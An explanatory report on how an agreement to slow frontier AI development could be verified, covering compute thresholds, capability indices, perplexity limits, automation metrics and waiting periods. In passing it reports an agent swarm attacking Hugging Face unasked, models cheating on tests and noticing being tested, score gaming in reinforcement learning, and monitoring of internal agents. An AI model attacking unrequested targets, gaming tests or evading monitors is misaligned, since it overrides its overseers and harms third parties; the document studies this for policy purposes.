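# The limits of verifying an agreement to slow frontier AI development

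## What a pacing agreement would require and what must be checked

A pacing agreement is a commitment by companies or states to limit how fast AI capabilities grow, without necessarily halting development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for such a slowdown. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, published a three-step plan. He added an outline for legislation on 30 November, and a few hours later the leaders of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, proposed their own limit.

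All of these proposals face the same difficulty. A company that develops AI more slowly than it could gives up something valuable and gets little in return unless its rivals slow down too. It therefore needs verification, which means using evidence that does not depend on a party's word to check that the party keeps its commitment.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. It is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, so companies guard the file against theft.

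Training sets a model's weights. It starts with pretraining, in which the model works through an enormous body of text and other data and predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), while the training software adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Developers then use other techniques to draw out particular skills. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software shifts the weights towards whatever earned a high score. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this sequence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and adds that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which stage of progress in pretraining. A developer may therefore discover what a model can do only after building it, which is a problem for any agreement that forbids building models above a certain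 level of ability.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers have used thresholds such as 10^25 operations to define which models a rule covers. Inference is running a trained model to produce output. It also needs computing power, and a company can use more of it to let a model reason for longer or to run many copies at once.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own more capable successors. A partial form already exists. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems (reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). In the full form, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. OpenAI stated in September that this "is not happening today" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*),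 and Amodei thinks it may become possible in the near future. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that people could lose control of systems that design their own successors, so securing and monitoring each generation would matter much more.

### Amodei's plan of September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is an incident in July 2026, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that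 within 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over much of the internet.

The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside assessors continuing access like an employee's, so that they can confirm that it follows its own safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, without waiting for others.
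2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects that some of this will need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to arrange among themselves.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

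Amodei calls the first step the key one for making any pacing commitment verifiable. He says evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Such checks can verify a great deal, but only at companies that let the evaluators in.

The idea of a slowdown is older than this plan. An open letter called for a pause in 2023, and *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and could do little deception or hacking, so Amodei compared studying them for such behaviour to studying human psychology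 by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can observe and try to correct. Amodei therefore argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers spend it on alignment, the work of making models behave as their makers intend.

If a delay helps only by making room for safety work, a party that delays and does nothing else complies with the agreement without serving its purpose. Someone therefore has to check how the time is used as well as how long the delay lasts. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist, Saif Khan and their co-authors at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggest a version of pacing that would set thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. Companies would then get incentives to move resources from the riskiest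 research to work that makes further automation safer. To verify that shift, an outsider would have to know what a company's researchers, computers and, increasingly, AI agents are working on.

### Five principles for a law

The second essay turned the plan into an outline for legislation. In it Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great and that building it safely is possible. The law would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and would have five elements:

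1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and again before release. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security. The government could block a release and also the training or internal use of a model.
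3. **Embedded evaluators.** The September commitment would become compulsory for every frontier company, on the pattern of bank supervision.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", in the words quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Work on safety would probably be exempt, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
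5. **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds, each with its own safety and security requirements, and would block models that cross a threshold without meeting them. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no values for the thresholds.

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and Anthropic already follows a shorter one of 14 days. The waiting period is the hardest of the five requirements to see from outside. A regulator can notice the release of an untested model because releases are public, but only the company's internal records would show whether engineers let a new model write training code on its twentieth day.

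In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports risk assessments but cannot see how to specify a report that a determined company would find hard to game. He argues that Anthropic has already written one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another that it treats as the real one. Outside auditing of the reports would help, if the auditors have access to the facts behind them.

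Representative Greg Casar went further, responding to the essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Under a ban, someone would still have to verify that a given model was below the forbidden level and that nobody was secretly building one above it.

### OpenAI's evolving limit

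In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, unlike Amodei, start with a limit on how far AI may exceed people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human abilities grow. Their second principle is similar to Amodei's thresholds, in that a developer should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. For the first threshold, they would concentrate on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

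They favour using perplexity, alongside other evaluations, to locate the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token on average, and lower is better. Pachocki had proposed the measure eight days earlier and published its logarithm for OpenAI's models, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki wants developers to commit to a first limit and not cross it until monitoring has reached a concrete milestone.

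Pachocki gave no figure or date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The proposal also did not settle what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman has called the limit "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The identity of the verifier seems the most important of those details, because without one, competitors would have only each other's promises to rely on.

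### Why each party needs evidence before it slows

The labs face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it. Two equally strong companies keep their relative positions whether both slow down or both race, but slowing down gives them time for safety work, while racing carries more risk. If only one slows, the other pulls ahead and still builds the dangerous model, so the world is hardly safer. Each company may therefore prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race and still choose to race, for fear of being the only one to slow.

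Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that every week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release something better and win its customers, investors and best researchers. Rodriguez also notes that OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable requirements.

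A pacing agreement would reverse that condition, so that each party holds back as long as the others do. But a party can act on this condition only if it can observe what the others are doing, and at present it mostly cannot. Altman and Brockman write that when OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other labs worked to comparable standards.

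Checks must also detect cheating quickly, because even accurate proof would be of little use if it arrived a year later. Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, as Freedom Bunker reported. Suppose two companies start level and agree to wait 90 days before using each new model to help build the next, but one secretly ignores the agreement. After two generations, the honest company is about six months behind, which matches the lower figure in Amodei's estimate of the US lead over China. If the cheating company's newer models also speed up its research, the gap is larger.

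A long lead makes weak verification less risky, since the leader can be deceived for a while and still be ahead. This is one reason Amodei combines pacing with export controls on chips. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he says democracies should keep their lead over autocracies as large as possible so that they have the "breathing room" to pace themselves. But the policy may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Hot Air reported that the state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions aimed at China, and a government that sees the plan that way is unlikely to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors.

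Companies can still slow down a little without verification. OpenAI paused, and Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. These delays are about as long as one company can sustain by itself. The year or two that Amodei hopes for is many times longer, and a company or government seems unlikely to accept that without verification.

### Three questions for a verifier

Whatever form an agreement takes, a party that wants to rely on it has to answer three questions about the others.

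The verifier must check whether the parties have declared everything, because an agreement can regulate only the models, computing centres and research programmes that the verifier knows about. Public releases are a poor guide to what exists. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that OpenAI's published perplexity record includes an internal model well ahead of GPT-6.2, the best it had released. OpenAI chose to disclose that model. A state or company that wanted to cheat would not disclose such a model, and the verifier would have to find it by other means.

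A pacing agreement must check whether developers correctly measured what they declared. OpenAI's perplexity figures come from the company's internal code, and outsiders cannot check them, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Even if every developer reported honestly, the figures would be hard to compare, because each developer trains on a different mixture of data and tests on a different set, as Pachocki acknowledges. Correct measurement requires a common method applied by someone other than the developer.

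A measurement can be complete and accurate but still be a poor guide to how dangerous a system is, and training compute is the familiar example. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that an AI system's abilities and risks come increasingly from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. A count of training operations includes neither. According to The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall over time, so it has proposed eventually moving from compute thresholds to capability thresholds.

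A party can pass on the first two questions and fail on the third without lying. Suppose that in 2023 OpenAI and its rivals had agreed not to train any model with much better perplexity than GPT-4. OpenAI declares all its models, and inspectors rerun the measurement on each one and get the same figures. Almost three years later, they measure GPT-5.2, find little difference from GPT-4, and certify that OpenAI has kept the agreement. But in those years the company has taught its models to reason step by step before they answer, mostly through training after pretraining. The scores in this hypothetical example are real. According to thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from this later training and barely changed perplexity. Pachocki concedes more generally that such reasoning drastically raises capabilities without changing perplexity.

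Altman and Brockman would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which should catch some of what it misses, but each addition makes the second question harder. Arithmetic operations are fairly easy to count, but the count indicates little about danger. A broad set of capability tests is more informative, but it gives the parties much more to dispute: which tests to include, how to run them, and how hard testers must try to elicit a model's best performance.

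## Measuring how fast capabilities are growing

An agreement that limits the speed of AI development needs a way to measure that speed, and AI research has no accepted measure. Negotiators could count the operations used to train a model, or they could test the finished model. They could also track how much AI research AI systems now do themselves, which is the process Amodei most wants to slow. Or they could leave speed unmeasured and require developers to wait a set number of days between models.

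### Training compute

An inspector can estimate training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, without access to the model itself. The estimate is the product of the number of chips, their maximum speed, the fraction of that speed they reached and the length of the training run. Developers know the exact figure but usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in remarks reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

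The parties would have to agree on how to count operations. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or, faster but less precisely, with 8-bit numbers. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, 8-bit operations run about 4.4 times as fast, according to Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. An inspector who knows only how long the chips ran could misjudge the number of operations by a factor of four. The parties would also have to decide whether to count reinforcement learning, which Anthropic includes in its published figures.

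In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Algorithmic progress means better model designs, data and training methods, which let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations.

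*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. It gives each model an ability score C and fits the equation C = k ln F + b, where F is the training compute, k is how much ability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. It estimates k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family differ in compute but share a training recipe, and finds an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed level of ability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

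Suppose lawmakers set a threshold at 10^26 operations because they judge that models trained with that much compute are dangerous. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, a developer can build an equally capable model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. An unrevised threshold would then be 36 times too high. Ho and colleagues estimate that even if a hard cap held training compute constant, better algorithms would still add about 0.3 units a year on their scale of ability, which is more than half the frontier's recent pace of about 0.55 units a year.

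The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The three Llama families alone give yearly gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Over two years, the 10^26 operations would shrink to 6.3 × 10^24 with fourfold yearly gains, or to 2.5 × 10^23 with twentyfold gains. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the highest estimate but had no strong reason to exclude it.

A single yearly factor may also misdescribe the gain, which could depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, one design saves about 10% of the compute at 10^20 operations and makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this, so they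 assumed the same gain at every scale. If Davidson is right, new algorithms help a small project less than the calculation above implies, and a low compute threshold goes out of date more slowly than a high one.

Anthropic has responded by asking for a lower threshold. McCandlish said the company described 10^26 operations as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish also said that relying on the higher figure alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. At a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold cut offsets about 15 months of algorithmic progress, after which lawmakers would have to lower the threshold again.

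The LessWrong user backslashN was more pessimistic about Kaplan's figures, calling them really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let algorithmic advances become public on the assumption that inspectors watch every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If dangerous models need less compute, inspectors have to watch more clusters. Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more. Nesov reasoned that if Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it. Both numbers are guesses, but Nesov is right that a typical Claude model is a poor indicator of how much compute the most capable one requires.

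Compute may matter more for finding new algorithms than for any one training run. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better methods largely by trying out ideas, and each trial uses chips. A limit on all the computing power a company uses for research would slow this search, unlike a threshold for single training runs. Such a limit would also be harder to verify, because inspectors would have to track thousands of small experiments as well as a few conspicuous runs.

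### A capability index

An agreement could instead limit what finished models can do. Researchers usually measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, but each benchmark is informative only over a narrow range of ability. A capability index combines many of them into one number. In the version that Ho and colleagues built, a model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

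score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty. The slope α describes how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty, and it is lower for a test that mixes easy and hard tasks. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On a hypothetical test with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 88%. If the difficulty were 3.5, they would score 0.3% and 7%. At a difficulty of 0, both would score above 99%, so the test could hardly separate them.

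Researchers see only the scores and have to infer the abilities, difficulties and slopes from them. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a computer to find the values that reproduced those scores with the least error. This method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests they did take. Only the gap C − D affects a score, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the researchers placed it at the difficulty of an old benchmark called WinoGrande. An ability of 2.65 therefore means little by itself, and the distance between two models is easier to interpret. A year of progress at the frontier is 0.55 units, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

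This method needs no information about how a developer trained its model, and anyone can apply it to a publicly available model. The research organisation Epoch AI, where three of the five researchers worked, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a regularly updated version that uses different units. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on that index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A regulator who set a limit at 155 could not be confident whether that model was above or below it.

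The choice of tests is a larger problem, because a single number assumes that a model which is better at one thing is better at everything. Suppose a model scores 80% on tests of programming and 40% on tests of understanding images, and that every test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2. With one test of each kind, the best fit is the ability that predicts the average score of 60%, which is 2.20. With three programming tests and one image test the average is 70% and the ability 2.42. With one programming test and three image tests, the figures are 50% and 2.00. The model has not changed, but its rating has moved by 0.42 units, or about nine months of progress at the frontier. (A full fit would also re-estimate the difficulties from other models' results, which could soften or sharpen the effect.)

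Real models are uneven in this way. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also roughly doubles its weight in the index. These details would matter to companies negotiating a capability limit. A developer close to the cap would prefer tests that its model fails, although for marketing it wants tests that its model does well on.

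A regulator would also have to decide who runs the tests and on which models. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index that uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 when analysts include Anthropic's internal models, so an outsider with only the public models would have underestimated it. The abilities that matter most for AI research are also becoming harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

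Ho and colleagues tested whether their index could serve as an alarm for sudden acceleration. In simulations where capabilities began growing twice as fast, their method usually detected the change within two to three months. In simulations with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under the worst conditions. They recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation. The method seems much too unreliable to justify a penalty, and a delay of two to three months is long in a field where the leading companies are only a few months apart.

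Even when an acceleration is real, its cause can be uncertain. In the historical data, the method finds a break in April 2024, after which the frontier rose by 0.69 units a year instead of 0.35. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributes it to reasoning models. What happened next at Anthropic is disputed. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that progress there has roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research.

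In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread running since 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Each company therefore had one acceleration of about the same size, and Anthropic's may be the gain from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later. If so, the jump will not necessarily happen again. If METR is right, each better model could speed up development of the next, and a pacing agreement would be far more urgent. The index scores fit both explanations, and the evidence that might decide between them is inside Anthropic.

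### Pretraining loss compared with the index

Developers measure perplexity, OpenAI's preferred metric, after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. They run the model on text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also known as pretraining loss. If the logarithms are natural, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to about 47%.

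Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favors the measure because he thinks progress in pretraining should stay informative over a long period. Most modern benchmarks, he says, would make little sense for GPT-2, and GPT-4 had largely exhausted the older ones. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he considers it an inadequate basis for a limit, mainly because it misses the gains from later training, as Pachocki conceded. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal index. The figures below are from IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

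| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

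Developers could also manipulate the loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so one such token in the test data makes its perplexity infinite. Anyone would notice this trick, but the authors expect that subtler ones exist. They propose that technical auditors read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Some cases would still be arguable. For example, a company that starts training its models to predict several tokens at once may have found a better method, a way around the limit, or both.

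Comparing models from different companies looks more manageable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create one dataset for testing them all. Another difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, since part of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, as Pachocki concedes in a passage quoted in Mint's *Explained*. A schedule that lowered the permitted loss in equal steps would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

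Kaplan warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. Larsen and colleagues think further training of today's pretrained models may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a limit on loss, saying it would slow development somewhat and companies could add to it later. Kaplan would combine several measures: capability scores after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how far AI accelerates research, embedded auditors, and a wait before a company uses a new model to build the next.

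### The share of AI research that AI does

Recursive self-improvement happens inside companies, and tests of public models show little of it. Anthropic made this point in *When AI builds itself*, arguing that measuring AI's effect on AI development requires direct evidence from the developers. In September 2026 the company published three measurements of its own, described in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026).

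One is an index of research automation. Anthropic estimated that from August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and took some part in more than 90%. Exame's *Esse jovem de 16 anos fez o Claude criar slides* (2026) describes the index as experimental and explains that Claude "led" work if it could carry out most of the task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The index is at least more systematic than some earlier evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

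An outsider cannot check how Anthropic divided its research into tasks, how it weighed a minor repair against the design of a new training method, or whether its staff correctly judged which tasks Claude had led. A company under a limit could also lower the figure, for example by having engineers give Claude ten narrow instructions instead of one general instruction. Similar work would get done, but Claude might no longer count as having led it.

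The share is also a poor guide to speed. Suppose AI does its part of the work instantly and people do the rest as fast as before. If AI does 26% of the work, research takes 74% of the original time and runs about 1.35 times as fast. At 36%, it runs about 1.56 times as fast. But going from 80% to 90% would double the speed, from five times the original to ten. A limit on the share would therefore have to be much stricter at high shares, where errors in classifying tasks would also do the most damage. This example simplifies real research, in which AI takes time and computing power and may do work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

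Anthropic's second measurement concerns the oversight of agents. The company examined more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time on its internal platform. It described its monitoring by coverage, latency and escalation rate, which are roughly how much of the agents' activity the monitors check, how quickly they respond and how often they pass a case on. The monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A separate system reviews certain records afterwards and flags one or two cases per thousand.

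A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss most violations. To find out which, an outsider would need to plant known violations among the agents' actions and count how many the monitors catch, or read a random sample of the actions that passed. An outsider can't do either with only the published rates. The rates also depend on what Anthropic counts as a decision, since dividing the same activity into smaller steps would lower them.

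For the third measurement, Anthropic calculated that 6% of its research computing power went to safety in the week from 13 to 20 July 2026, including alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and evaluation. An outsider could not tell whether that week was typical or how the company decided which work counted as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so the same experiment could reasonably be counted as safety work or as product work. The percentage can also fall while safety work grows. If research compute tripled and the safety share dropped to 4%, safety researchers would have twice as much compute as before.

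This figure is nevertheless directly relevant to the purpose of pacing. An agreement that required companies to shift resources towards safety, as the Institute for Progress suggested, would need some version of it. Computing centres already log which jobs run on which chips, so an auditor with access to the logs could check the total and then dispute how the company had labelled the jobs.

### A waiting period between models

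Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days seems to avoid most of these difficulties, because days are easy to count. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count longer delays before public release as pacing, since companies can keep building more capable models in the meantime. Amodei's wait would instead bar companies from using the new model for research, which would slow development, but by less than the number of days suggests.

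A 90-day wait normally delays the next model by less than 90 days, because the company can keep working with its previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one would make it 2.5 times as fast. In 90 days the company does as much with the old model as it could have done in 72 days with the new one, so the wait delays it by 18 days. The 14-day wait that Anthropic already observes would delay it by less than three days. If the new model made research four times as fast, the 90-day wait would cause a 45-day delay. The rule therefore has the most effect when models improve in large jumps, which is also when a company gains the most by secretly breaking it.

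The days are easy to count once someone has decided when the count starts. Amodei's rule would apply to a "significantly more capable" model, so the regulator would still need a capability index or something like it to decide which models qualify. Developers also save many intermediate versions of a model during training. Nesov thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably both keep pretraining existing models, in which case a new model may emerge gradually, with no obvious completion date. A company could start the count at an early version and finish training during the count, or release a series of small improvements, none of them significant on its own.

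The regulator would also have to define "use". Under the likely exemption for safety work, a new model could write better graders to catch bad behaviour, and engineers could then use those graders to train its successor. To check compliance with the exemption, the regulator would have to review each task the model did during the wait.

When the waiting period ends, the company can apply the more capable model to everything at once. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up of unused progress an overhang, and point out that almost every way of slowing AI creates one. Companies would accumulate better algorithms that they can't yet fully use under a cap on pretraining loss, and finished models under a waiting period. Spies could steal either, and a company that broke the agreement could quickly reach the capabilities it would have had without it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research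 on pretraining algorithms as well as training runs. To check compliance, a verifier would need to know what a company's researchers have discovered and chosen not to use.

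## Why testing gets harder as models improve

Amodei's capability thresholds and waiting period would both depend on tests of finished models. These tests were fairly easy to interpret when models failed most of them. Today's models solve many of the hardest tasks testers can write, sometimes cheat, and can often tell that someone is testing them.

### What a test result can prove

In a capability test, a tester gives the model a task with a checkable outcome, such as a faulty program to repair. The model works through a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and read files, until it finishes or reaches its limit on time or tokens. A grader then scores the outcome. A safety test uses the same setup to look for bad conduct, such as exceeding permissions or misreporting what the model did.

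A model shows that it can repair the program by doing so honestly. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but it may also have lacked a suitable tool, refused the task, held back or been unlucky. METR, the evaluator that estimated Anthropic's acceleration, runs each task six times, and a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 53% chance (0.9^6) of failing all six. At the usual 95% confidence level, six failures rule out only success rates above about 39%. Someone who ran the 10% model 50 times on the same task would almost certainly get at least one success.

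It is easier to show that a model does something than to show that it doesn't. One lie proves that a model sometimes lies, but 100 honest answers are compatible with a lying rate of up to 3%, even if the test conditions match real ones. This is a problem for a pacing agreement, because a party that wants to keep a model has to show that the model can't do something.

### Tests that run out of hard tasks

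A benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models once it becomes too easy for them. MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, reached that point within a few years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024 every frontier model has scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score higher. Newer tests have become too easy faster. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and its successor Claude Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

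METR designed the time horizon, a measure that should stay useful for longer. METR rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the person's working time, and the model usually finishes much faster.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest took people a second or so, such as picking out which of four files probably contains a password. The longest took about 30 hours. The researchers collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours, and ran 13 AI models on the same tasks. For each model they then fitted a curve, which one can write as

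chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models of early 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. With that β, it would complete about 80% of tasks that take a person ten minutes and 20% of tasks that take a little over four hours. Across all the models since 2019, the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

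The method needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's horizon, but models' horizons soon exceeded the longest tasks. Suppose the longest tasks take 30 hours. By the formula, a model with a 40-hour horizon would solve 56% of them, and a model with an 80-hour horizon would solve 70%. If the suite has five such tasks, the second model would be expected to solve less than one more than the first, although it is supposedly twice as capable.

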